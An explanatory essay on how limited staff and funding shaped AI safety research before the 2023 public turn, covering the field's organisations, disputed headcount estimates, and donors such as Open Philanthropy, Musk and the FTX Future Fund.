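# How shortages of people and money shaped AI safety research before the public turn

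## Who worked on AI safety before 2023, and what was the public turn?

To the people who built the field, AI safety meant trying to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Until late 2022, a small circle of researchers in a few institutes, university centres and company teams worked on it, and a handful of donors paid for much of their work. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, newspapers and governments were discussing the same danger. One explanation for why these researchers had worked on some problems and not others is that they were short of people and money. A competing explanation is that they chose the problems they believed mattered most.

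### What the community meant by AI safety

The AI safety community consisted of the people and organisations who said they were working to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is one that threatens to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Membership depended on the aim of the work, so a mathematician who studied how an idealised agent should make decisions belonged if she hoped to prevent a disaster caused by future AI. An engineer who made image recognition more reliable for carmakers did not belong, even if she could have used his techniques.

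In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a wider definition, under which any project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include a study of a hiring program that discriminates against women. The two philosophers find the definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

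Most researchers in mainstream machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains systems on data, tried to improve the performance of systems they could already build and test. Safety researchers wanted to know how to make a far more capable system do what its makers intended, a problem they came to call alignment. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a computer science professor said he had stayed away from this "fringe" topic, though he suspected it mattered more than his own, because he would have lost his funding and could not have supported as many students. A graduate student recalled that the arguments for AI safety had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but moral philosophy about the value of future people changed his mind. The professor's case shows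 that money could decide a researcher's topic, but two interviews cannot establish how common either experience was.

The community also published differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences that began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so for those papers they extended an existing collection with work from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary bibliographic data. Safety researchers often discuss their newest work in such posts, so the collection misses part of what the early community wrote. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual world, free of academia's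 baggage but perhaps also lacking some of its strengths.

AI ethics, the other large body of research on harm from AI, concentrated on discrimination, opaque decisions and unequal power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as concerned with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. The two literatures overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Much of their disagreement was about priorities. Broadly, critics on the ethics side thought talk of extinction distracted from harms already under way, and some on the safety side thought a possible catastrophe would be far larger than those harms.

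### The organisations

The oldest of the organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky recognised the alignment problem between 2000 and 2003, and the institute then turned most of its research towards it. Campos and Schiff's academic chapter on the field's donors and organisations, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, dates the change to 2005. The dates may differ because the early institute hoped to build a safe AI itself. Its stated purpose until 2006, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" artificial intelligence.

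The institute changed its name in 2013. It had agreed to do so to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit (MIRI, 2013). The institute had also handed its training in rational thinking to another organisation, which left research as its only focus. For the next several years, its staff worked mainly on mathematical problems they considered basic to alignment, a line of work known as agent foundations.

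Philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. It brought philosophers, mathematicians and economists together to study humanity's long-term prospects, including AI among other subjects, and closed in April 2024. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for AI risk to a much larger readership. Campos and Schiff date the institute to 2003 and the book to 2013, but FHI's own page gives 2005 and 2014, and their chapter's bibliography also dates the book to 2014.

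The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became an important donor to the field. At first, volunteers ran FLI's projects, with co-founder Victoria Krakovna as coordinator. FLI's *Our history* page records a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 where AI researchers from universities and companies met specialists in economics, law and ethics. A grant programme for safety research followed that year. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave the field a base in a leading computer science department.

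Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna, made AI risk a focus area in 2016 and soon became the field's largest donor. Holden Karnofsky led its work on the subject. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Three companies had safety teams, whose members worked alongside colleagues trying to make AI more capable. DeepMind, which began in 2010 and later became part of Google, had ties to the older community from the start. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led its safety team for a time, and with four other researchers they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped bring the subject into academic machine learning. In 2021 Amodei,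 his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Christiano also left OpenAI and set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

These people disagreed about the danger. Campos and Schiff describe MIRI and FHI as convinced that alignment was extremely hard and that AI would at some point improve very suddenly. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky expected more gradual progress, which would leave time to experiment and learn, and they thought the technical problems were more manageable. The two groups would therefore have had reason to do different research even with the same budget.

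### Where the people came from

Two overlapping movements supplied much of the staff. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a group blog that grew out of essays by Yudkowsky on reasoning, morality and AI. They valued explicit argument and numerical estimates, and were willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. The effective altruists, who took that name in 2011, set out to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Students who worried about AI could turn to their conferences, local groups and websites, including 80,000 Hours, which specialised in career advice.

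It is harder to establish whether the two movements supplied *most* of the people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper in the journal *First Monday*, treats ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk as foundational to the field, and traces how forums, career advising, forecasting and prize competitions held the community together. Campos and Schiff likewise put the two movements at the centre of their history. Neither work counts researchers by how they entered the field, and some important figures, including Russell, had already made their careers in computer science. It is therefore reasonable to say that the movements supplied most of the community's core, but the claim is weaker for its university and company teams.

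Taillandier and colleagues cite surveys that describe effective altruists as mostly male, white, university-educated and between 25 and 34 years old. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of MIRI's and FHI's members had a background in technical AI research.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compared problems by three tests. Importance is the scale of a problem, or how much good would come of solving it. Tractability is how much of the problem additional work would solve. Neglectedness is how little work it already receives. The purpose was to judge the next dollar or the next person, whose contribution can be very different from the average of all those before. Written out for people, the comparison is a product:

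good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more people) × (% more people that one person adds)

The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Suppose a graduate can join either 10,000 researchers working on a disease or 100 working on AI safety (the numbers are invented). She would enlarge the disease field by 0.01% and the safety field by 1%. If the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, her work on AI safety does a hundred times as much good. If AI safety is only a tenth as tractable, her work there still does ten times as much. Joining a small field can therefore do much more good even when nobody is sure how to make progress in it.

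By this test Open Philanthropy judged AI risk to be extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. This reversed a verdict from 2011, when Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people he considered qualified to judge had endorsed its mission. He later concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Taillandier and colleagues argue that the three criteria leave a good deal of room for intuition, despite looking rigid. The tractability of AI safety, for example, depended on forecasts about machines that did not exist. Neglect is also ambiguous evidence, since experts may avoid a problem because it pays badly, as the professor did, or because they think it isn't real.

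The test also makes it harder to separate the effects of scarcity from those of belief, because one of its inputs was the number of people already at work. Someone who chose an area of AI safety because nobody else was working on it was acting on a belief about what mattered most, and the shortage of people had helped form that belief.

### The public turn

The public turn began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and ran through 2023. Millions of people could now converse with an AI system, and Microsoft and Google hurried to release their own products. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

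In May 2023 another Turing laureate, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google and spoke publicly about his fears of what AI might do. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it. Some prominent AI ethics researchers criticised the emphasis on extinction in the call for a pause, and asked why Hinton had not spoken up when Google pushed out their colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

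In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration. The British and American governments also created AI safety institutes that year.

The press had noticed AI risk before. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke about it in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* was published, and the *Timeline of AI safety* labels 2013 to 2022 a period of "mainstreaming". After ChatGPT, the audience grew and governments became involved. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and its Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety, collapsed with it. A simple comparison of the field before and after that month therefore mixes a surge of attention with a sudden loss of money.

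The effects on the community were quick. MIRI shifted much of its effort to explaining the danger to a broad audience, and Open Philanthropy rapidly expanded its grants for AI policy. Campos and Schiff also describe a large influx of people who wanted to enter the field and a surge of demands on its few existing experts.

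## How many people worked on AI safety, and how good are the counts?

Perhaps 30 to 50 people worked on AI safety in the mid-2010s, and about 400 did by the end of 2022. Nobody kept a register of the field, so these figures are recollections and estimates. A careful estimate for 2022 ranged from 200 to 1,000 people. This uncertainty mattered for judging how neglected the field was because, other things equal, the argument for joining it is five times as strong if it had 200 people as if it had 1,000.

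### From two institutes to a few dozen people

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) surveyed organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and reported that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014. It gives budgets for that year but not staff numbers. One researcher who was around in 2015 later guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI at the time.

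By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in AI safety, but most of the programmes must have been tiny. MIRI, still the largest technical group, ended the year with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came next, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI lab, had between 0.5 and 1.5. Counts of the field are usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each give it 20 hours a week count as one.

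These four groups had between 10 and 14 full-time technical researchers. MIRI's fellows made up at least half of them, so one small institute's choice of problems strongly shaped the technical field. The total leaves out FHI and the academics who had recently won grants from FLI. The company figures are also uncertain because they rest on anecdotes about hiring, which DeepMind had not confirmed. Some of the growth at DeepMind and OpenAI was a transfer of several key researchers from non-profits and universities.

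Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time and later joined OpenAI's board, told *The Atlantic* in 2024 that the whole community had been about 50 people around 2016. She gave that number from memory, but it fits the survey reasonably well. A dozen technical researchers at the four largest groups, plus FHI's philosophers, a few academics, and the people who ran the organisations and gave out the grants, would total about 50.

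Over the next few years, rough counts of technical researchers appeared in talks, posts and news articles: about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Most came without a list of names or organisations that anyone could check.

### The counts of 2022

A much more detailed count appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Its compiler listed 21 research groups and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on technical safety research. For sources, he preferred staff pages, then employees, then author names on publications, and finally LinkedIn. The largest groups were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with 25 people, and DeepMind and OpenAI, with 20 each. MIRI had 10.

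The biggest entry on the list was a group of 80 people who worked alone, were studying for a degree or had joined a training programme. The compiler first estimated their number from the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work. Readers pointed out that many of the most prominent authors were already on the list under their employers, so he looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and counted only those not already listed.

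The technical total came to 277, with a range from 99 to 558. A similar list for governance, strategy and other non-technical work came to 86, with a range from 41 to 203. The compiler rounded these to 300 and 100. He obtained each range by adding up all the low guesses and then all the high ones, so a total would reach either extreme only if he had erred in the same direction everywhere. That would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated, but less so if they shared a cause, such as too strict an idea of what counts as safety research.

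80,000 Hours had until then put the total at 300. On 19 December 2022 it raised this to about 400 people working directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research. The organisation described the change as a better estimate and not as a sign that the field had grown, and the work behind it took about two days. It combined three estimates:

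| Basis of the estimate | Technical research (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Organisations plus a share of relevant academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| The September 2022 list, with some organisations reclassified | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

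80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of the three, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. An ordinary average would have given the highest figure more weight. For technical research the result is

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

and for governance and strategy it is about 107. The sum, 419, rounds to the published 400.

The September count was one of the three inputs to this figure, so the closeness of the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. The AI Watch estimate also drew on a list of organisations and staff, so it could miss many of the same people. Only the estimate with a wider allowance for academic research used a substantially different method, and its figure for technical researchers was at least twice as high as either of the others.

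### Who the lists missed

University researchers are the hardest group to count. A professor may spend a third of her time on methods that would help to control an advanced AI, yet never describe the work as AI safety. A list of organisations would omit her, while an estimate based on the share of relevant academic papers would count her as a third of a person or more, depending on which papers the estimator considers relevant. Even well-known centres are hard to count. The compiler of the September 2022 list published a successor in September 2025 that put the Berkeley centre at 10 people, down from 25. A member of the centre replied that the true figure was about 18, and that its website was an unreliable guide because some of the people on it did not work on safety.

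Companies rarely published the size of their safety teams. For Anthropic in 2022, the compiler guessed 15 technical researchers, with a possible range of 5 to 40, and marked his confidence as low. Counting is hard partly because an engineer's work can serve more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two careful people could disagree about whether someone who does this is a safety researcher.

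The totals depend partly on whether they include people in training. The September list included students and participants in research programmes, some of whom would later leave the field. By a different kind of count, about 450 of the effective altruism movement's roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members were working on AI safety in 2021. That is more than either of the 2022 totals, though it covers only one movement and an earlier year. The most likely reason is that "working on AI safety" included students, part-timers and support staff, whom a count of full-time researchers would exclude or discount.

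Counting support staff could triple the total. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as running organisations, in addition to the 400 who worked on the problem directly. It derived the 800 from the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations with good enough records. The underlying calculation gave a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357 people, which is too wide to show whether support staff outnumbered researchers.

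For non-technical work, it was often unclear whether an organisation belonged to the field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, studied many aspects of AI policy, and only a few of its staff were concerned with catastrophic risks. One reader of the September list argued that its first non-technical total, 93, should be about 55. The compiler accepted some of the corrections and lowered the total to 86, but kept his figure of 10 for the Georgetown centre.

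### A growth rate run backwards and forwards

From the September list, the compiler also estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. If that rate held throughout, the 300 technical researchers of 2022 imply

300 ÷ 1.28⁶ ≈ 68

in 2016. This is more than Toner remembered for the whole community, though not wildly so.

The rate depends on an assumption about how each group grew, because the compiler did not have yearly counts. He assumed that every group grew linearly from zero at its founding to its size in 2022, which gave fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. For the 2025 list, he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which raised the 2016 figure above 100. This put 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, whereas AI Impacts found only three or four there at the end of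 2016. The compiler agreed that his early figures were too high.

Taking the starting and ending figures from different counts can also easily distort growth rates. One informal estimate had about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. Replacing the 100 with the September list's 300 raises the rate to 58% a year, but that figure mostly reflects the difference between a quick estimate and a long list.

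At the 28% annual growth rate, the 300 technical researchers in 2022 would have grown to about 630 by 2025 (300 × 1.28³). The 2025 list had about 600. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because the compiler's fitted curve passed below his own count for 2022. Extended to 2025, that curve gave 484, about a fifth too few. The list also contained errors (it entered one organisation twice, with 10 people and again with 40), although the corrected total was still 604.

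The number of non-technical workers grew from 100 to 500 over the same three years, or 71% a year, against 26% for technical researchers. The non-technical group probably did grow faster. About 195 of the 489 non-technical workers on the 2025 list were at organisations or programmes that began in 2023 or later. Governments had started hiring by then, with 50 of these workers at the European AI Office and 25 on the policy side of Britain's AI institute.

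The fivefold increase overstates the change. Some 128 of the 489 people worked at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, both better known for work on the present harms of AI. The twelve organisations named on both lists grew from 76 people to 166, or about 30% a year. Even that may overstate the growth, because the 2025 list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher said that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The public turn clearly brought many people into policy work, but part of the apparent growth came from a wider definition of the field.

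Even without a fitted curve, the 2022 data show that a good part of the growth before the public turn came late. Nine of the technical organisations on the September list, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, had opened since the start of 2021, less than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Together they had about 70 researchers, a quarter of the technical total.

### Beside the rest of machine learning

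In 2018 more than 8,000 people attended NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Assuming 28% growth, there would have been about 110 technical safety researchers that year, or about one for every 70 attendees. Attendance is an imperfect measure because it includes students and recruiters and omits the many researchers who didn't attend. A 2022 estimate put the number of people working to make AI more capable at over 100,000, which would mean more than 300 for each technical safety researcher. The compiler of the September list thought this far too high because he would count only people who advanced the state of the art. He still had little doubt that those people greatly outnumbered the safety researchers.

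Safety research probably became a smaller share of AI research even as it grew. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or about 41% a year. Technical safety research grew more slowly than 41% a year on both of the compiler's lists. Staff and papers are crude measures of research effort, though, because many of OpenAI's new employees sell or maintain products.

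### The number in 2026

The 2025 list gives a total of 1,100 technical and non-technical people. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, considers this probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that call their work AI safety. In the article, published by 80,000 Hours, she estimates that a few thousand people now focus on the most important risks from AI that can match human abilities. For comparison, she notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. She gives no list to support her estimate, and it covers a broader set of dangers than the early community's, so the difference between 400 and a few thousand can't be treated purely as growth.

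Company staff account for some of the gap. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint, reports a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 list had only about 105 at the first three. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, outsiders paid to find security flaws, and staff who protect users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said its figures were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company materially understated how many employees worked daily to reduce risks from advanced AI.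 None of the companies supplied its own number.

An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs found no reliable headcount for that year. It estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety during 2026, several times the number of researchers in the field when ChatGPT came out.

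## How much money was there, and who controlled it?

Organisations devoted to AI safety spent less than $2 million in 2014. By 2021 Open Philanthropy alone was awarding more than $80 million a year for work on AI risk. The early money came from a few private supporters of two institutes. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy became funders later, and for nine months in 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another large source.

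Totals for the field are easy to misread because donors announce money long before researchers spend it. A pledge is a promise to give, a grant is an award to a particular recipient, and spending is what the recipient pays for salaries, offices and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, won a grant of more than $5.5 million in August 2016 but probably spent only about $50,000 that year.

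### Before 2015

Campos and Schiff trace the field's first funding to a small group of private donors, including Peter Thiel, MIRI's main supporter. In 2014 MIRI spent about $950,000 and FHI about $800,000, which together make up AI Impacts' $1.75 million estimate for the whole field. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. At that rate the two institutes could have afforded about six people, but non-profits paid far less, so they could employ more.

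### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading researchers from universities and companies signed it, and Musk responded by committing $10 million, nearly six times what the field had spent the year before.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals from anyone with a relevant idea. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 teams won about $7 million, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy. The other 36 averaged about $150,000 for up to three years, or roughly $50,000 a year. FLI kept $4 million for later rounds.

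The winners included several established computer scientists who had built their careers outside the AI safety community. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI research, received money to study how a system can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. Other teams worked on legal liability, autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Francesca Rossi, another winner and the president of the field's main international conference, said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Her remark suggests that even well-placed academics had few other funders to apply to for this kind of work, though as a grant winner she had reason to praise the programme.

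Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. FLI had planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in the first wave, according to *Future of Life Institute grant*, a page from GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began. Open Philanthropy's contribution was only about a tenth of the $11 million programme, but the foundation also influenced the grants. Dario Amodei, who later became one of its technical advisers, sat on the review panel, and a member of its staff helped design the final budgets. Open Philanthropy thought some value would have been lost across about ten projects without this help.

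Musk made his pledge in January 2015, but AI Impacts assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year because university administrations take months to release money. It assigned 37% of their spending to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years. Even without the grantees, the field's spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015. MIRI and the companies each accounted for about $700,000 of the increase.

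In 2016 spending doubled again, to $6.56 million. MIRI, FHI with its new strategy centre, and the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain accounted for about 70% of it. The companies' share, about $1.6 million, is the least certain figure because it is a guess about staff time multiplied by the assumed $300,000. This method also makes the field's growth look faster than it was. According to AI Impacts, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would appear to cost about ten times as much for the same work.

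### Open Philanthropy's grants

AI Impacts forecast that the field would spend $10.5 million in 2017, but called this a very loose guess. That March, Open Philanthropy awarded nearly three times that amount to a single organisation.

| Year | Spending by the whole field | Open Philanthropy's AI grants, by year of award | Largest single grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | none recorded | – |
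| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.19 million | $1.19 million to FLI |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $6.56 million | $5.56 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | $43.2 million | $30 million to OpenAI |

The first column of figures comes from AI Impacts, and the next from a dataset on the field's history that appeared in July 2026. The two figures for 2016 are identical, which looks like a copying error. To check, it is possible to add up the foundation's grants from a list that riceissa (2017) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The list contains five grants for AI risk in 2016:

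- $5,555,550 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI
- $500,000 to MIRI
- $264,525 to George Mason University
- $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online
- $32,000 to AI Impacts

These add up to $6.55 million. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* now lists the George Mason grant as $277,435, which brings the total to $6.56 million. The match with AI Impacts' estimate is almost certainly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The Berkeley centre had barely begun to spend the grant that made up 85% of the foundation's total.

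The dataset is less reliable about what the money was for. It classes all $6.56 million as technical safety funding, although about $500,000 went to work on policy, strategy and future scenarios. It also omits grants that Open Philanthropy filed under other headings. In 2016 the foundation gave $100,000 to FLI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and $1.34 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to the community. AI Impacts counted both organisations as part of the field. Including these grants raises the 2016 total to $8 million.

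The OpenAI grant distorts the series much more. It makes up 69% of the $43.2 million for 2017, and without it the foundation's giving would have doubled from the year before instead of growing more than sixfold. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) sets out payments of $10 million a year for three years. Counting only the first payment would reduce the 2017 total to about $23 million, even if all other multi-year grants were still counted in full in the year they were awarded.

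Even the $10 million a year is a poor measure of spending on safety research. OpenAI could spend the money as it chose, and most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable. AI Impacts' forecast drew on estimates that OpenAI's safety team cost about $450,000 for 2017. Open Philanthropy gave the money mainly to gain a say in how OpenAI approached safety, and expected less benefit from the research it funded.

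Annual totals also depend on the year in which a large grant is counted. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than it awarded for AI in all of 2017. The grant was its largest AI recommendation of 2019, but the foundation counted it in its review of 2018.

Giving peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, which included $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2022 the foundation awarded at least $72 million under its AI heading, and two awards made up 38% of that. A typical grant was much smaller than the yearly totals suggest. Over the foundation's history, its median AI grant was about $257,000, while a few very large awards pulled the average up to about $1.67 million.

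Open Philanthropy did not record all its funding for the field as AI spending. In 2022 it gave $2 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and $4.5 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, but it recorded both as spending on the growth of effective altruism. The grants it did record as AI spending had reached about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. That total covers every year since the foundation began funding the subject, so it is not comparable to another field's annual budget.

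### The smaller donors

Jaan Tallinn of FLI became the second major donor. He provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. The fund distributed $5.5 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $18.1 million in 2022. The 2026 dataset counts all of this as AI safety money, although the fund also supports other causes. For 2023 the dataset lists $42.3 million, but a separate review of the fund's grants found that about $30 million went to AI safety.

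The Long-Term Future Fund served people whom larger donors might have overlooked. Since 2017 it has given small grants to individuals who wanted to learn the subject, change careers or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could try the fund, but it was only partly independent, since about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

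The cryptocurrency boom brought large gifts in 2021. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, nearly nine times its 2016 budget, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it another $4 million. FLI received a cryptocurrency donation of about $665 million, twice as much as Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI by 2023. Most charts of AI safety funding leave this donation out because it would dwarf everything else and because FLI did not spend it right away. The 2026 dataset records only $39 million in grants from FLI over its whole history, so the donation did little to increase funding for the field's researchers in the short run.

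### The FTX Future Fund

FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022. By August the fund had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, according to the more inclusive of two estimates. The 2026 dataset lists $18.7 million in grants with named recipients. The fund gave $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a new organisation running experiments on language models; $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant; and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, for work on alignment theory. If the fund had kept giving for a year at the rate implied by the $32 million estimate, its AI grants would have come close to Open Philanthropy's.

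FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money, including people who had already planned their work around it. Even the $32 million may be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it announced.

The 2026 dataset misleadingly compares the $18.7 million with a "launch pledge" of about $160 million and counts the difference as money that FTX promised but never delivered. The $160 million was probably the total the fund had committed to all its causes by September 2022, including pandemic prevention, rather than a promise made at its launch. The $18.7 million covers only AI safety. A fair measure of the broken promises would compare what the fund committed to AI safety with what its grantees were able to keep, but neither figure is known precisely.

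The collapse left the field dependent on its older donors just as public interest grew. Tallinn's fund gave much more in 2023 than in 2022, but Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell well below the previous year's total, to about $46 million. The definitions behind the two totals may differ, and multi-year awards distort both. Even so, philanthropic funding for AI safety probably fell in 2023, the first year in which much of the public had heard of the problem.

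### What it meant to depend on one donor

In explaining its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share in this case because OpenAI had other substantial sources of money. It added that this was less true of its other grantees in the field.

MIRI's case shows how much the foundation's opinion could affect a group's budget. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. The foundation was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, and it found the technical quality of the work difficult to judge. The grant covered more than a quarter of that year's budget of $1.75 million. A year later the foundation awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute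 general support 2017*. That was $1.25 million a year, about 70% of what MIRI had spent in 2016.

The foundation's doubts therefore seem to have limited how fast MIRI could grow, but they didn't force it to work on something else. MIRI got most of its 2016 budget from other people and kept its mathematical research programme. An organisation without its own loyal supporters would have found it harder to ignore the foundation's preferences.

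The Center for AI Safety, which later organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy then made a final award of $1.87 million, which it called an "exit grant" and expected to cover about one year of operations. That was more notice than many donors give, but the centre still had only about a year to replace a funder that had given it more than $9 million in six months.

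Fixed-term grants posed a similar problem even when the donor remained friendly. In early 2017 AI Impacts warned of a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants that supported FHI and FLI's grantees would run out. It advised donors not to pass up good opportunities just to save money for 2018, because new funding might well arrive before then, and FLI had just announced another funding round.

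Campos and Schiff argue that the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is hard to overstate. In their view, the foundation could express its strategic preferences and ideology through fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations all at once. But it sometimes funded groups whose plans it doubted, such as MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* likewise mentions reservations about FLI's plans for 2016. Such doubts did not always prevent a grant, but they could easily affect its size.

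The people who made these decisions also knew each other well. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that its technical advisers Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement. The disclosure let outsiders judge the conflict of interest, and some overlap was hard to avoid in a field of about 50 people. But applicants who failed to persuade this group had few other sources of funding.

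### Was the field poor?

AI safety had little money compared with the rest of AI. The US National Science Foundation spent $194.6 million on information and intelligent systems in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. This was 59 times what the AI safety community spent that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the budget covered three programmes, and only one of them, Robust Intelligence, was mainly about AI. If that programme received a third of the money, its share was about $65 million, still 20 times the safety field's spending.

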